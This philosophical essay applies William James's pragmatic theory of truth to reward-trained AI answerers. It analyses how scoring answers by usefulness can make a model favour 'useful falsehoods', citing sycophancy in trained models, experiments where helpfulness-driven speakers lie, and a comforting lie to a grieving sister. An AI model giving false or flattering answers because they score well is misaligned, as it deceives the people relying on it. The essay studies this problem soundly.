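# Usefulness as the Test of a True Answer: William James's Theory of Truth and the Problem of Useful Falsehoods

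## What James claimed, and how usefulness can be used to score an AI's answers

The pragmatic theory of truth is a family of views, first developed in America, that explain truth by the practical difference true beliefs make. The best-known version comes from the psychologist and philosopher William James (1842–1910), who held that a true belief is one that works. Developers of an AI system that answers questions can now apply a similar standard by scoring each answer on how much it helped the person who asked, then adjusting the system to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. True answers usually help people more than false ones, so such a system should mostly learn to tell the truth, but cases where a false answer helps more are a problem.

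Suppose a woman asks such a system when the last train home leaves. It leaves at 11:10. She is always five minutes late, so if the system tells her 11:10, she reaches the platform at 11:15 and pays $40 for a taxi. If it tells her 11:00, she gets there at 11:05, finds the train still at the platform, assumes it is running late, and rides home. Which answer should score higher?

The woman is the asker and the system is the answerer. An answer's payoff is how much better or worse off the asker is for receiving it. "11:00" is a useful falsehood, meaning a false answer with a higher payoff than the true answer to the same question.

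### James's theory of truth

In *Pragmatism* (1907), lectures he gave in Boston and New York the winter before, James called truth "one species of good," whereas most people treat truth and goodness as separate things. In the second lecture, he defined the true as "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief." His argument starts from the value people put on truth. If true ideas did nothing for life, or if only false ideas were useful, nobody would have come to think of truth as precious or of its pursuit as a duty. That is a good reason to think that truths are generally useful, but it doesn't show whether each truth is more useful than each rival falsehood, which matters for a scoring rule because it has to judge answers one at a time.

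James applied the idea to a doctrine he disliked. Idealist philosophers of his day believed in the Absolute, an all-embracing mind in which every evil is already overcome. The belief comforts people by letting them stop worrying now and then, which James called taking a moral holiday. He therefore called it true "in so far forth," meaning as far as the comfort went. But he also held that what is better for us to believe is true unless it clashes with some greater benefit, and that it is most likely to clash with the benefits of our other beliefs. The Absolute came with a logic he rejected and paradoxes he could not accept, so he gave up the belief but still took his moral holidays.

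James gives a fuller account in the sixth lecture, *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*. He accepts the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of ideas with reality, and explains that an idea agrees with a reality when it leads a person to that reality, or close enough to deal with it better than they otherwise would. Truth "happens to an idea" as events bear it out. Most beliefs are never fully checked. They circulate on credit, like banknotes, and we can rely on them because somebody somewhere has checked. After giving the example of a lost walker who follows a cow-path to a house, James writes that one can call an idea "useful because it is true" or "true because it is useful," and that the two phrases mean the same. He uses "true" for the idea that starts the checking and "useful" for what the idea does once the check succeeds.

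A belief can be profitable without being true in James's sense, though readers often take the pair of phrases to mean that any profitable belief is true. The belief that the last train leaves at 11:00 earns the asker $40, but it also leads her to expect an empty platform, and she finds a train there. Nothing has confirmed the belief, and she explains away the evidence against it.

Later in the lecture, James gives the line that critics quoted most, that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking." He immediately adds that he means expedient "in the long run and on the whole of course," because a belief that fits all experience so far may not fit what comes next. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the center, was expedient for centuries and is false. James called it an "impudent slander" to say that pragmatists let people call whatever they find pleasant true, since the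 facts and the stock of existing truths leave a believer so little room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) notes that James never says how long the long run should be. It also reports the standard complaint that some truths are clearly useless and some falsehoods clearly useful. Bertrand Russell was among those who attacked the theory, and James replied that his critics took his words too literally and missed their spirit.

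The other two founders of pragmatism tied truth more closely to inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce, who came first, identified it in 1878 with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate." John Dewey eventually preferred the term "warranted assertibility," which a claim has once it has held up under investigation and testing.

### From a believer to an answerer

James was writing about beliefs, and an AI system gives answers. In the AI safety literature, a system that only gives answers is called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling such systems, defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions." This restriction is attractive because a very capable system with flawed goals has fewer ways to do damage if it can only reply, but it can still do damage through what its answers lead people to believe. Heitzig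 (2026) notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle precisely in order to be informed, and hence moved, by the answer.

In James's picture, one person holds the belief, acts on it, runs into the facts and corrects it. With an oracle, the answerer chooses the words, the asker believes them, acts on them and lives with the consequences, and someone else may score the answer. So an answer's usefulness depends on the asker's habits as well as on the timetable. A punctual person who is told "11:00" for an 11:10 train gains nothing and waits ten extra minutes. The constraint James relied on is also weaker. A woman who knows that the train leaves at 11:10 can hardly make herself believe 11:00, however much good it would do her. An answerer with the correct timetable in its data can easily tell her 11:00, and will tend to if that answer scores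 better.

James once discussed a man who asks what time it is and is told, "I live at 95 Irving Street." The reply may be true, but James sees no duty to give it, and he says a false address would have done as well. When a truth and a falsehood both bear on the situation, however, he says that the truth "must always be preferred." By that rule, 11:10 is a better answer than 11:00. He seems to base the rule on his claim, a little earlier in the lecture, that untrue beliefs do harm in the long run as surely as true ones do good. That claim is plausible for beliefs that people use for years, but harder to defend for a train time that someone needs once.

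A score begins to matter in training. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the usual procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), sycophancy being a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from examples of good responses, have it write several responses to a question, and rate them. They then adjust the model to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward. OpenAI combines several rewards, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Correctness and helpfulness are scored separately, and their relative weight affects what the model learns. If the $40 were the whole reward,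 training would make "11:00" more common. It might also teach the model to take ten minutes off departure times in general, including for askers who are never late.

### Definition, sign and training target

Arguments over James tend to confuse three roles that usefulness can play. It can define truth, so that calling a belief true means saying that it works. It can be evidence that a belief is true, in whatever sense of "true" one prefers. Or it can be a training target, the quantity that training is meant to increase, which requires no view about truth.

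Philosophers have long distinguished the definition of truth from the signs of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this distinction from Richard Kirkham, who separated saying what it is for a statement to be true from finding a feature by which to judge whether a statement is probably true. According to the entry, pragmatic theories are better suited to judging truth, and to explaining what speakers do when they call something true, than to defining it, though James tended to overlook or blur the difference.

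There are good reasons to treat usefulness as a sign of truth. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who compared truth to a primary good, something useful for almost any purpose a person might have. False beliefs can succeed too, but "their success is not robust" because they fail when someone acts on them in a different situation or for a different goal. Suppose that two days later the asker leaves a restaurant two minutes' walk from the station at 11:03. She catches the train if she correctly believes it leaves at 11:10, but pays for a taxi if she believes it leaves at 11:00. The false belief worked once because of how she happens to plan her evenings, and one success of that sort is weak evidence of truth. Success across many unrelated situations is much stronger evidence, because a false belief would have to get lucky in each one.

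The training target can go wrong even if you reject James's definition of truth. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated speakers in a small game where it is clear what counts as true. The game has nine objects, each combining a color and a shape, and every color and shape has a fixed value. For example, green is worth 2 points and a circle is worth 1. The listener doesn't know these values and must pick one of three objects. The speaker knows all the values and may send one message about one feature, such as "green is worth 2," which the listener takes literally.

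One of the simulated speakers is designed only to give the listener accurate beliefs, and it chooses among the true messages at random. Another chooses its message by how many points the listener can expect to earn. Across all 84 possible sets of three objects, the points-driven speaker sent true messages only 36 percent of the time. For example, it would say that circles are worth 2 when that would steer the listener to the best object in view. Its listeners earned 1.28 points on average, against 0.54 for the truthful speaker's listeners. When Sumers and colleagues tested the listeners with the same beliefs across every possible set of three, the advantage disappeared, and the points-driven speaker's listeners averaged 0.52.

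The result changed when the speaker had to consider all nine objects in choosing its message. It told the truth 53 percent of the time, and its listeners averaged 0.95 on sets of three. In the limiting case, where it always sent its best message, it sent only true ones and the average rose to 1.28. The larger set of choices played roughly the role that James gave to the long run. The truthful speaker is a weak baseline, though, because it picks its truths without regard to what the listener needs to know. A points-driven speaker that always sent its best message for the three objects at hand was truthful less than half the time, but its listeners still did better across all the sets (0.71) than those who heard random truths.

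These speakers are formulas, but *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) tested actual language models, including GPT-4, in the same game. Training on human ratings improved both their honesty and their helpfulness, so the two need not conflict in practice. Prompting the models to reason step by step made them give more weight to helpfulness, which often made smaller models less honest.

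James's followers have as much reason as his opponents to object to the train answer, because James judged usefulness over the long run and the whole of experience, while a reward covers only the period the developers scored. One way to avoid this problem is to never reward a system for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system trained this way, which learns to estimate the probability of statements from a fixed body of data. They call such a system honest when its outputs are "entirely unaffected by a utility function of downstream effects." An honest system in this sense can still be mistaken, but its training gives it no incentive to answer 11:00 because the asker is always late.

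### From answer to payoff

Between an answer and its payoff lie a belief, an action and a fact. The letters below keep them apart.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the train case |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | the answer | "11:00" |
| *b*(*a*) | the belief the answer produces in the asker | the last train leaves at 11:00 |
| *d*(*b*) | what she does on that belief | reaches the platform at 11:05 |
| *s* | the fact | the train leaves at 11:10 |
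| *u*(*d*, *s*) | the payoff when that action meets that fact | $40 |

The payoff of an answer is *U*(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*d*(*b*(*a*)), *s*), measured relative to what would have happened without any answer, in this case a taxi. If *a*\* is the true answer, then a false answer *a* is a useful falsehood when *U*(*a*, *s*) > *U*(*a*\*, *s*). Here the two payoffs are 40 and 0. The reward, *r*(*a*), is the developers' attempt to measure *U*. A false answer can also get a higher reward than the true one without helping anybody. Because training responds only to *r*, the term useful falsehood covers that case as well.

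In the formula, an answer's truth affects the payoff only through how well the asker's action suits the fact. Payoff therefore reliably favors true answers only if the asker believes the answer and acts well on it, the answer doesn't change the fact, the belief matters only through the action, and the payoff is measured by results rather than by the asker's opinion. The late traveler fails the condition of acting well on the answer.

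Whoever sets up the reward has to decide whose benefit counts. The asker is the obvious choice, but the answer also affects a punctual friend if she passes on the time she was given. Many training schemes record only the reaction of someone who never needed the answer. Bengio and colleagues criticize training on human feedback on these grounds, because it rewards answers for their effect on evaluators' preferences.

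The developers must also decide when to measure usefulness. On the first night, the false answer leads by $40 to nothing. If the evening at the restaurant is counted too, the two answers are level, and one more evening like it puts the true answer ahead. OpenAI faced the same choice with real users. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that an update to one of its models had "focused too much on short-term feedback," and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

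A usefulness score also depends on who or what does the measuring: the asker, a hired rater, or a record of what happened. *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) leaves it to the user. The paper proposes a design, not yet built, for an AI system's long-term memory of one person's affairs, and cites Peirce, James and Dewey as precedent. The system has no independent check on truth. It decides whether to keep an entry partly by whether acting on it gave results the user judged useful, and a false entry should lose its place as the failures add up. Miteski admits that a false entry that happens to succeed in the short term is harder to dislodge, and regards this as an accurate picture of human memory. The train time would be harder to dislodge than he allows for, because when the asker comes out of the restaurant at 11:03 and hails a taxi, she does not know she could have caught a train and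 so has no failure to report.

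## The walker lost in the woods: when usefulness rewards true answers

The late traveler did better with a false train time only because of how she habitually acts on train times. The best-known example in James's *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth* involves no such habit. James imagines being lost in the woods, starving, and finding what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks of a house at the end of it and follows it, he saves himself. The thought is "useful here because the house which is its object is useful." On a day when he didn't need a house, he could check the same thought just as easily, but it would do nothing for him.

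Suppose the walker can ask someone whether the path leads to a house. If there is a house, the true answer leads him to food and the false one leaves him sitting in the woods. If there is none, the true answer saves his strength and the false one sends him to an empty pasture. The true answer is better for him in both cases, so we should work out which features of his situation make it better.

### Four conditions and a proof

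The walker meets all four conditions that follow from the payoff formula, and these are the features of the example that matter. He takes the answerer at its word and picks the better option. What he hears doesn't affect whether the house is there. Believing in the house does him no good unless he walks to it. His payoff depends on whether he eats, not on how reassuring he found the answer. Each condition fails in some cases, since people misuse good forecasts, forecasts can change the outcome when people believe them, some beliefs console people even if they never act on them, and raters judge in a hurry.

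The answerer may be unsure, so it answers with a probability. If seven in ten of the paths that look like this one lead to a house, the true answer is *p* = 0.7, and any other report *q* counts here as false. An answerer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A plain yes or no is a probability of 1 or 0.

Now take the conditions in turn. Since the walker believes the report and acts well on it, he responds to *q* with the action *d*(*q*) that would have the best expected payoff if the probability really were *q*. Since the answer does not change the fact, the house is there with probability *p* whatever he hears. Since the belief matters only through action, his payoff is *u*(*d*(*q*), *s*), with nothing added for how the belief feels. And since results set the payoff, developers who score the answer record that same quantity. The expected payoff of reporting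 *q* is therefore

*V*(*q*) = *p* · *u*(*d*(*q*), house) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*d*(*q*), no house).

The report affects this formula only through *d*(*q*), so by choosing a report the answerer is in effect choosing an action for the walker. When the probability is *p*, the true report leads the walker to an action with the highest expected payoff. So *V*(*p*) ≥ *V*(*q*) for every *q*, and no false answer has a higher expected payoff than the true one. The argument also works when the fact can take more than two values.

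The proof concerns expected payoffs. On three paths in ten there is no house, and on those a walker who hears "0.2" and stays put is better off than one who hears "0.7" and goes. But the answerer can't tell in advance which paths those are, so over many such paths the false report leaves walkers worse off on average.

The condition that the walker "acts well" is also demanding. Suppose there is a house, but the footbridge on the way to it has collapsed and he would drown trying to cross. The false answer "no house" then saves his life, though a good answerer would tell him about the bridge. The walker fails the condition because he is wrong about what would happen if he followed the path, and the false answer happens to cancel that mistake. The proof assumes that once he knows the fact he asked about, he knows how each action will turn out, at least on average.

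### One walker and one threshold

Suppose following the path gains the walker 10 if the house is there and loses him 5 if it isn't, while staying put gains 0. If the probability that the house is there is 0.7, following the path has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. At any probability *p*, the expected value is 15*p* − 5, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. The walker therefore sets off if he is told a probability above 1/3 and stays where he is if he is told a lower one.

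Reports of 0.99 and 0.34 therefore earn the same 5.5 as the true 0.7. The 0.99 report is badly wrong, since it implies that one such path in a hundred fails when thirty do. But this walker goes the same way at the same speed whichever of these numbers he hears. Training the answerer on his payoff alone would push its reports to the correct side of 1/3, but they could then settle anywhere on that side.

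Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, works through a similar case about the weather. Alice loses 2 units of utility if she carries an umbrella on a dry day, and being caught in the rain without one leaves her 3 units worse off than having it. She should take it when the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 2/5, so forecasts of 45 and 95 percent are worth the same to her. In any choice between two options, the threshold is the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly failing to act. For the walker it is 5/(5 + 10). Levinstein adds a complication that resembles the case of the collapsed bridge. If Alice doesn't mind light rain, the umbrella is only worth taking for heavier rain, and a true forecast of "rain" can lead her to carry it when she would rather have left it at home. He has no general rule for how finely an agent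 should divide up the possibilities, though he leans toward the finest division the agent can manage.

### Many askers

A hiker on a marked trail with three days' food might ask about the same path. He gains only 1 by reaching the house and loses 9 if the path peters out and he can't find the trail again, so his threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If he hears 0.7, he stays on the trail. If he hears 0.99, he leaves it, and his expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. The exaggeration therefore harms him, although it didn't hurt the starving man.

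To average over everybody, put all the askers on the same scale. An asker with threshold *t* gains 1 − *t* by following the path to a house and loses *t* by following it to nothing. (The starving man's 10 and 5 become 2/3 and 1/3 after dividing by 15.) On this scale, following is worth *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* to that asker, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. An asker follows the path when *t* is below the report *q*. If thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, with as many askers near one value as near any other, the average payoff is the integral of *p* − *t* from 0 to *q*:

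*pq* − *q*²/2.

This is greatest at *q* = *p*. The table compares some reports when the true probability is 0.7.

| Report *q* | Expected payoff to the starving walker | Average payoff over all askers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 0.41 | 5.5 | 0.203 |
| 0.70 | 5.5 | 0.245 |
| 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.203 |

A false report falls short of the true one by (*q* − *p*)²/2, so reports of 0.41 and 0.99, equally far from 0.7, do equally badly. On a report of 0.99, everyone with a threshold between 0.7 and 0.99 goes when they should have stayed. On a report of 0.41, everyone with a threshold between 0.41 and 0.7 stays when they should have gone. In both cases the other 71 percent of askers act as they would have on the true report, so the loss is only about a sixth of the total. Small errors do very little harm because they mislead few people, and the choice made almost no difference to those few.

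A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability earns the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The averaged payoff is strictly proper. The starving man's payoff on its own is proper but not strictly so, because a report of 0.99 earns the same expected score as a report of 0.7. The averaged payoff is *q* − *q*²/2 on a path that leads to a house and −*q*²/2 on one that doesn't. Apart from a constant of 1/2 in the first case, which the report can't affect, this is minus half the squared gap between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Meteorologists have long graded forecasts by that squared gap, called the Brier score.

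Scoring accuracy directly can easily work worse than scoring usefulness. Suppose the developers ignored payoffs and penalized the answerer by the distance between its report and the outcome, without squaring it. On these paths, reporting 0.7 would bring an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would bring only 0.3. The answerer would learn to report certainty whenever a house was more likely than not. In this case, the score based entirely on usefulness encourages honest reports, but this simple measure of accuracy does not.

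Statisticians developed the general theory. Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) set out the theory of proper scoring rules, which reward people so that they do best by stating the probabilities they really hold. Mark Schervish connected these rules to decisions in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). He proved that adding up the askers' losses always gives a proper scoring rule, however their thresholds are distributed and whatever amounts are at stake. The rule is strictly proper if there is some weight on thresholds practically everywhere between 0 and 1. Conversely, practically every proper scoring rule corresponds to some population of decisions. Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why anyone should care about accuracy at all, starting from practical value alone.

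Levinstein's assumptions are close to the four conditions. His agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility. A coin's chance of landing heads doesn't depend on what they believe or do. They get no value directly from a belief, such as the pleasure of feeling sure that their colleagues like them. He needs no condition about who judges the payoff, because nobody in his setup rates the outcome.

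With evenly spread thresholds and equal stakes, Schervish's method gives the Brier score. If most of the weight is on decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1, it gives something like the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. In Levinstein's example, a 0.01 yearly chance of a house fire calls for quite different insurance than a 0.0001 chance, but nobody would act differently on one in a million than on one in ten million. Which errors do the most harm depends on the population of decisions, but the honest report is always among the best. When the population is too narrow, however, some dishonest reports again do as well as the honest one. An answerer that served only starving walkers could exaggerate for years without harm, but the habit would harm anyone who later relied on it for a different kind of decision.

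The argument from the average is equally strong only if the answerer gives everyone the same number. An answerer that knew each asker's threshold could tell the starving man 0.99 and the hiker 0.7, and nobody would be worse off. Many assistants now remember their users, so this case is realistic. Under the four conditions, such an answerer still gains nothing by exaggerating, but it is no longer penalized for its mistakes, at least until the starving man tells the hiker the number he was given.

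### Success across many purposes

The averaged payoff quantifies Nozick's point, from *Invariances* (2001), that the success of false beliefs is not robust. The report of 0.99 works for every asker whose threshold is below 0.7 but fails for those whose threshold is between 0.7 and 0.99. Only the true report works for every asker.

In *Robert Nozick's Final Interview*, a 2001 conversation with Julian Sanchez, Nozick said that believing the truth is a good policy in general but not always useful. A parent at a child's trial, for example, might be better off unconvinced by the evidence if believing it would cause a suicidal depression. He also mentioned patients whose excessive optimism seems to improve their chances of recovery, and research in which people with overly favorable ideas of what their friends thought of them were happier and coped better than people with accurate ones. Nozick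 knew of no conclusive argument that people in these situations must believe the truth anyway.

These exceptions don't refute the proof, because each breaks one of its conditions. The parent suffers from the belief itself, regardless of what the parent does about the verdict, and the patient's optimism changes the fact it is about. The people with rosy views of their friends could be examples of either. The exceptions do show how often ordinary life fails to meet the conditions.

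Another of Nozick's examples is harder to dismiss because it meets the conditions. *Against All Likelihood* recounts his observation that Newton's physics is false but still predicts well, because within a certain range its predictions match or nearly match those of relativity. The same could be true of any theory people now use. An even spread of thresholds covers every way of acting on one number about one path, but it can't cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

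In that paper, David Lopez-Paz of Meta applies Nozick's idea to language models. These models begin by learning to predict text, so they first learn what people are likely to write. He argues that being likely in this sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for being true. If the claim that the capital of France is Berlin appeared often enough in the training text, a model would repeat it. A person who found the claim in one large source would drop it after hearing otherwise from teachers, newspapers and friends. As a parallel to a false belief that has worked well, Lopez-Paz describes an image classifier that has mostly learned to label green pictures as cows and beige pictures as camels. It does well until it is given a picture of a cow on a beach.

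He therefore suggests judging an answer by whether it stays the same when the circumstances of the question change. The model first lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might sway its answer, then answers from each perspective and keeps only what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, it might answer in turn as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, it should decline to reply. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers to the same prompt is a weaker check, since every vote depends on the same framing.

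Lopez-Paz offers this procedure as a sketch. He concedes that when he and three colleagues earlier trained classifiers on the same principle, they found only limited evidence that it beat ordinary training. He also points out that different prompts to one model are not independent sources. Varying the prompts can expose an answer that depends on how the question is framed, but not an error that runs through the whole training text.

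That limit matters when comparing his test with the score averaged over askers. Askers who follow the path either find a house or don't, and their payoffs depend on that, whatever the model would have answered from another perspective. In the sketch, the model checks its answers against more of its own answers, so a popular misconception about cow-paths could pass with both the rheumatologist and the endocrinologist. Lopez-Paz suggests bringing in other models, retrieved documents or experiments on the world. Of these, only the experiments come close to someone walking down the path.

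### How far this repairs James

The proof gives a more exact version of James's claim that untrue beliefs do harm in the long run, and it supports the claim well under the four conditions. A false answer can be as useful as the true one for a particular asker, but it can't be more useful in expectation, and it is less useful once the askers are varied enough. Under the same conditions, the critics' useful falsehoods can arise only by luck.

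But the proof does not give James a definition of truth. The formula contains the probability *p* before anyone acts, and a report's usefulness depends on how close it comes to *p*, so explaining what *p* means by the payoff would be circular. Nozick avoids the circle by keeping truth and usefulness separate. Dell'Utri (2005), in *Truth and Fallibilism*, reads him as holding that truth is correspondence to the facts and that it explains why our actions succeed. Nozick declined to define correspondence, expecting a theory of it to arrive nearer the end of inquiry than the beginning. He committed himself only to the claim that "something about the world makes true statements true." On this view, the walker succeeds because his belief is true, and his success is a sign of that truth.

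Dell'Utri doubts that Nozick can keep this position. Nozick also thought that evolution shaped our basic concepts, and Dell'Utri argues that, on a thoroughly evolutionary view, a set of beliefs succeeds because it suits its surroundings, with no need to mention truth. The walker's case suggests that the two explanations may differ little. A reported probability suits the surroundings of every asker, from the starving man to the hiker, only if it equals the share of such paths that lead to a house. For plain matters of fact and varied enough uses, the belief that suits its surroundings is the true one.

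James would probably object to the charge of circularity by asking what it means to say that seven in ten such paths lead to a house, if not that people who follow them find a house seven times in ten. In the lecture, his imaginary rationalist insists that a belief is already true even if nobody ever checks it. James replies that truth before any checking is just the possibility of a successful check, like the health of a man who isn't digesting anything at the moment. The developers of an answerer don't have to take a side, because both parties would grade the report against the same record of what walkers found at the end of the path.

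The result also partly answers the philosopher Stephen Stich's much more skeptical claim that, once we see the matter clearly, "most of us will not find any value" in having true beliefs. Loewer (1993) quotes this claim in *The Value of Truth* and calls it astonishing. For anyone who faces a range of decisions and meets the four conditions, the true report is worth more than a false one by a definite amount, (*q* − *p*)²/2 in the evenly spread case. But the amount depends on there being decisions to make, and many truths bear on hardly any.

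### Truths that are useful to nobody

A global score adds up the scores for many separate questions, and Levinstein weights each question by how likely anyone is to act on the answer and how much is at stake. The chance of rain gets a large weight, while the question of whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand gets almost none. An answerer trained only on payoffs would have no reason to get the Sahara question right or to say it didn't know.

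James saw the difficulty and had an answer to it. In *Pragmatism’s Conception of Truth*, he says that almost any object may some day become important for a while, so it pays to keep a stock of extra truths for situations that may never arise. People store them in memory and put the overflow into reference books. When an emergency calls for one, it comes out of "cold-storage" and does its work. He takes the same view of the hundredth decimal of π, which he says is settled now even if no one has computed it, and which would have to be right if anybody ever needed it. (John Machin had computed it two centuries earlier. It is a 9.)

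Schervish's theorem supports James up to a point, because even a remote possibility that someone will face a decision makes the honest report strictly best. But in training, if one asker in a million will ever act on the digit, a right answer is worth about a millionth of what it would be worth if everybody did, and ordinary variation in the other scores would hide the difference. The answerer would get the digit right only if what it learned from questions people do act on carried over. That seems likely for arithmetic, where one method gives every digit, and much less likely for an isolated fact such as the middle name of a minor official.

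We can't rank the truths people use by usefulness without knowing what people use them for. Levinstein imagines a fan who thinks her team has an even chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her estimate to 75 or 25 percent, or she can try a source that has a 20 percent chance of revealing the winner and will otherwise tell her nothing. Under the Brier score, learning the pitcher is better, because its expected penalty is 0.1875 and the other source's is 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, the other source is slightly better, with an expected penalty of about 0.55 against 0.56. A fan whose possible bets cover all odds evenly should look up the pitcher, and one who mostly faces choices that need near-certainty should try the other source.

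Neither source can leave her worse off on average. Levinstein cites a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never has negative expected value in a decision, which extends the proof about the walker from single answers to whole bodies of evidence. If the four conditions hold, an answerer that gives people truths they have no use for does them no harm beyond the time they spend listening. Developers who want the answerer to be right about the grains of sand or the official's middle name will have to check those answers against the facts, because they can't tell from askers' payoffs whether the answers are right.

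## Believing that other people exist: Russell's objection and James's replies

No decision depends on the number of grains of sand in the Sahara, so an answerer can't learn the right number from how well askers' decisions turn out. Whether other people exist matters to nearly every decision, but an answerer may be no more able to learn the truth about that from the outcomes. The English logician and philosopher Bertrand Russell used this question to argue against James in a 1908 article, which he reprinted in 1910.

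Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, considers someone who fears that solipsism is true, meaning that nothing exists except his own mind and its contents. A pragmatist tells him that it is useful to believe in other people. Russell agrees. The belief seems to work even if nobody else exists, and it makes for happiness, since even the worst misanthrope would not want to lose everyone he hates. But Russell writes that learning this is "not enough to allay my sense of loneliness," because the lonely man wants other people to exist and has learned only that it is useful to believe they do.

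Russell was building on the philosopher G. F. Stout, who had made the same complaint in 1907 in a review of a book by F. C. S. Schiller, an Oxford pragmatist and friend of James. Tim Button's *Other minds and God* quotes Stout's example of a neighbor's headache. Sympathy for the neighbor presupposes that he really has a headache. Stout objected that on Schiller's theory the belief in the headache would be true even if Stout were only dreaming that he had neighbors, as long as the belief helped him control the dream.

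Button sets out the argument in steps, where *p* can be any claim:

1. It is true that *p* exactly when it is useful to believe that *p*.
2. If it is true that *p*, then *p*.
3. So if it is useful to believe that *p*, then *p*.

If *p* is "other people exist", it follows that there must be other people because it is useful to believe in them. But the belief could be just as useful to a solitary dreamer. Hardly anyone would give up the second step, so we have to reject the first.

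Button doubts that James or Schiller ever accepted the first step. In his fullest statements, James gives conditions that a true belief must meet but doesn't say that meeting them is enough. Button therefore restates the objection without the word "true": if the sentence "other people exist" only describes how the speaker's own experiences will go, it isn't about other people.

### What the lonely man's payoffs leave out

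Suppose the lonely man asks an answerer whether other people exist and believes its answer. Whatever the answer is, he will go on talking to people and remembering their birthdays, because life goes more smoothly when he does. Suppose also that the comfort of believing in other people is worth 10 to him, and that their really existing is worth 100.

| Answer he believes | Other people exist | He is alone |
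|---|---|---|
| "Other people exist" | 110 | 10 |
| "There is nobody else" | 100 | 0 |

The comforting answer is better by 10 in both columns. He cares most about the 100, but that depends on the column, which his answer can't change. An answer's payoff is the difference the answer makes, so it doesn't include the 100. Training on payoffs would therefore favor "other people exist" whatever the facts were. Without the comfort, the two answers would tie, which the proof about the lost walker allows. The comfort breaks the tie because it violates the proof's condition that a belief matters only through action.

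An answerer that tells people they are not alone in the universe is no cause for concern. But suppose a woman asks whether her brother, who died in a hospital abroad, was in pain at the end. The answerer has the nurses' notes, which record that he was. The woman has no decision to make that depends on the answer, and she will never see the notes. "No, he was asleep" is the more useful answer, and no later event is likely to make it less useful.

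### Russell's other objections

Russell also argued that "true" can't mean "useful." If a pragmatist convinces him that a belief is useful and he then concludes that it is true, he has moved from one thought to another, which he couldn't do if the two words had the same meaning.

Russell was more willing to consider usefulness as a criterion, or sign, of truth. His example is a library catalogue. A good catalogue shows whether the library has a book, but "the library has it" doesn't mean "the catalogue lists it," because books go missing and new ones await cataloguing. He imagines a scholar of libraries who has lost all taste for reading and proposes to save the taxpayers' money by destroying the books and keeping the catalogue.

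A useful criterion must accompany the thing it indicates and be easier to check. Russell largely granted that usefulness meets the first requirement, writing that there seem to be few cases, if any, in which it is clearly useful to believe something false. But according to Unearned Wisdom, a website that summarizes his later *A History of Western Philosophy*, Russell argued in that book that "Santa Claus exists" would count as true under James's definition. Donaldson, in *What was James's Theory of Truth?*, notes that a shy man at a job interview may benefit from believing he is the best candidate even if he isn't. Donaldson adds that someone who memorizes the digits of √17 acquires many true beliefs and no benefit.

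Russell's main complaint was about the second requirement. He thought it far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of thinking so are good on the whole. To judge the effects, one would have to weigh the happiness that the Catholic faith brings against what Russell called stupidity and priestly domination. He made the same point about Rousseau's social contract. Historians can establish that no such contract took place, but the answer one gives to whether Europe is better off because the French revolutionaries believed in it depends on one's politics.

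This objection is weaker for small practical questions. When the walker reaches the end of the path, he learns both whether his belief was useful and whether it was true. A patient may even find it easier to tell that a treatment has worked than whether the doctor's explanation of it is correct. But for advice about religion, marriage or a career, the full benefit to the asker is about as hard to measure as anything in the social sciences. Developers then tend to measure something easier, such as whether the asker liked the answer. That test is easy to apply, as Russell demanded, but it doesn't measure the benefit to the asker.

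Russell added that pragmatists had given no general reason why truth and usefulness should go together. Without one, they would have to show it case by case, which requires already knowing which beliefs are true. The walker proof gives such a reason, but only under the four conditions. It also helps with an ambiguity that Russell found in the word "works." He said that a hypothesis works in science when the checkable predictions that follow from it come out right, but works for a pragmatist when the effects of believing it are good, including the emotions it arouses. An answerer's developers could reward either kind of success. The two rewards favor the same reports for askers who meet the four conditions and face varied enough decisions, but different reports for the lonely man.

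### The object has to be there

James answered both men at length and with some exasperation in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909). His replies do not all defend the same position.

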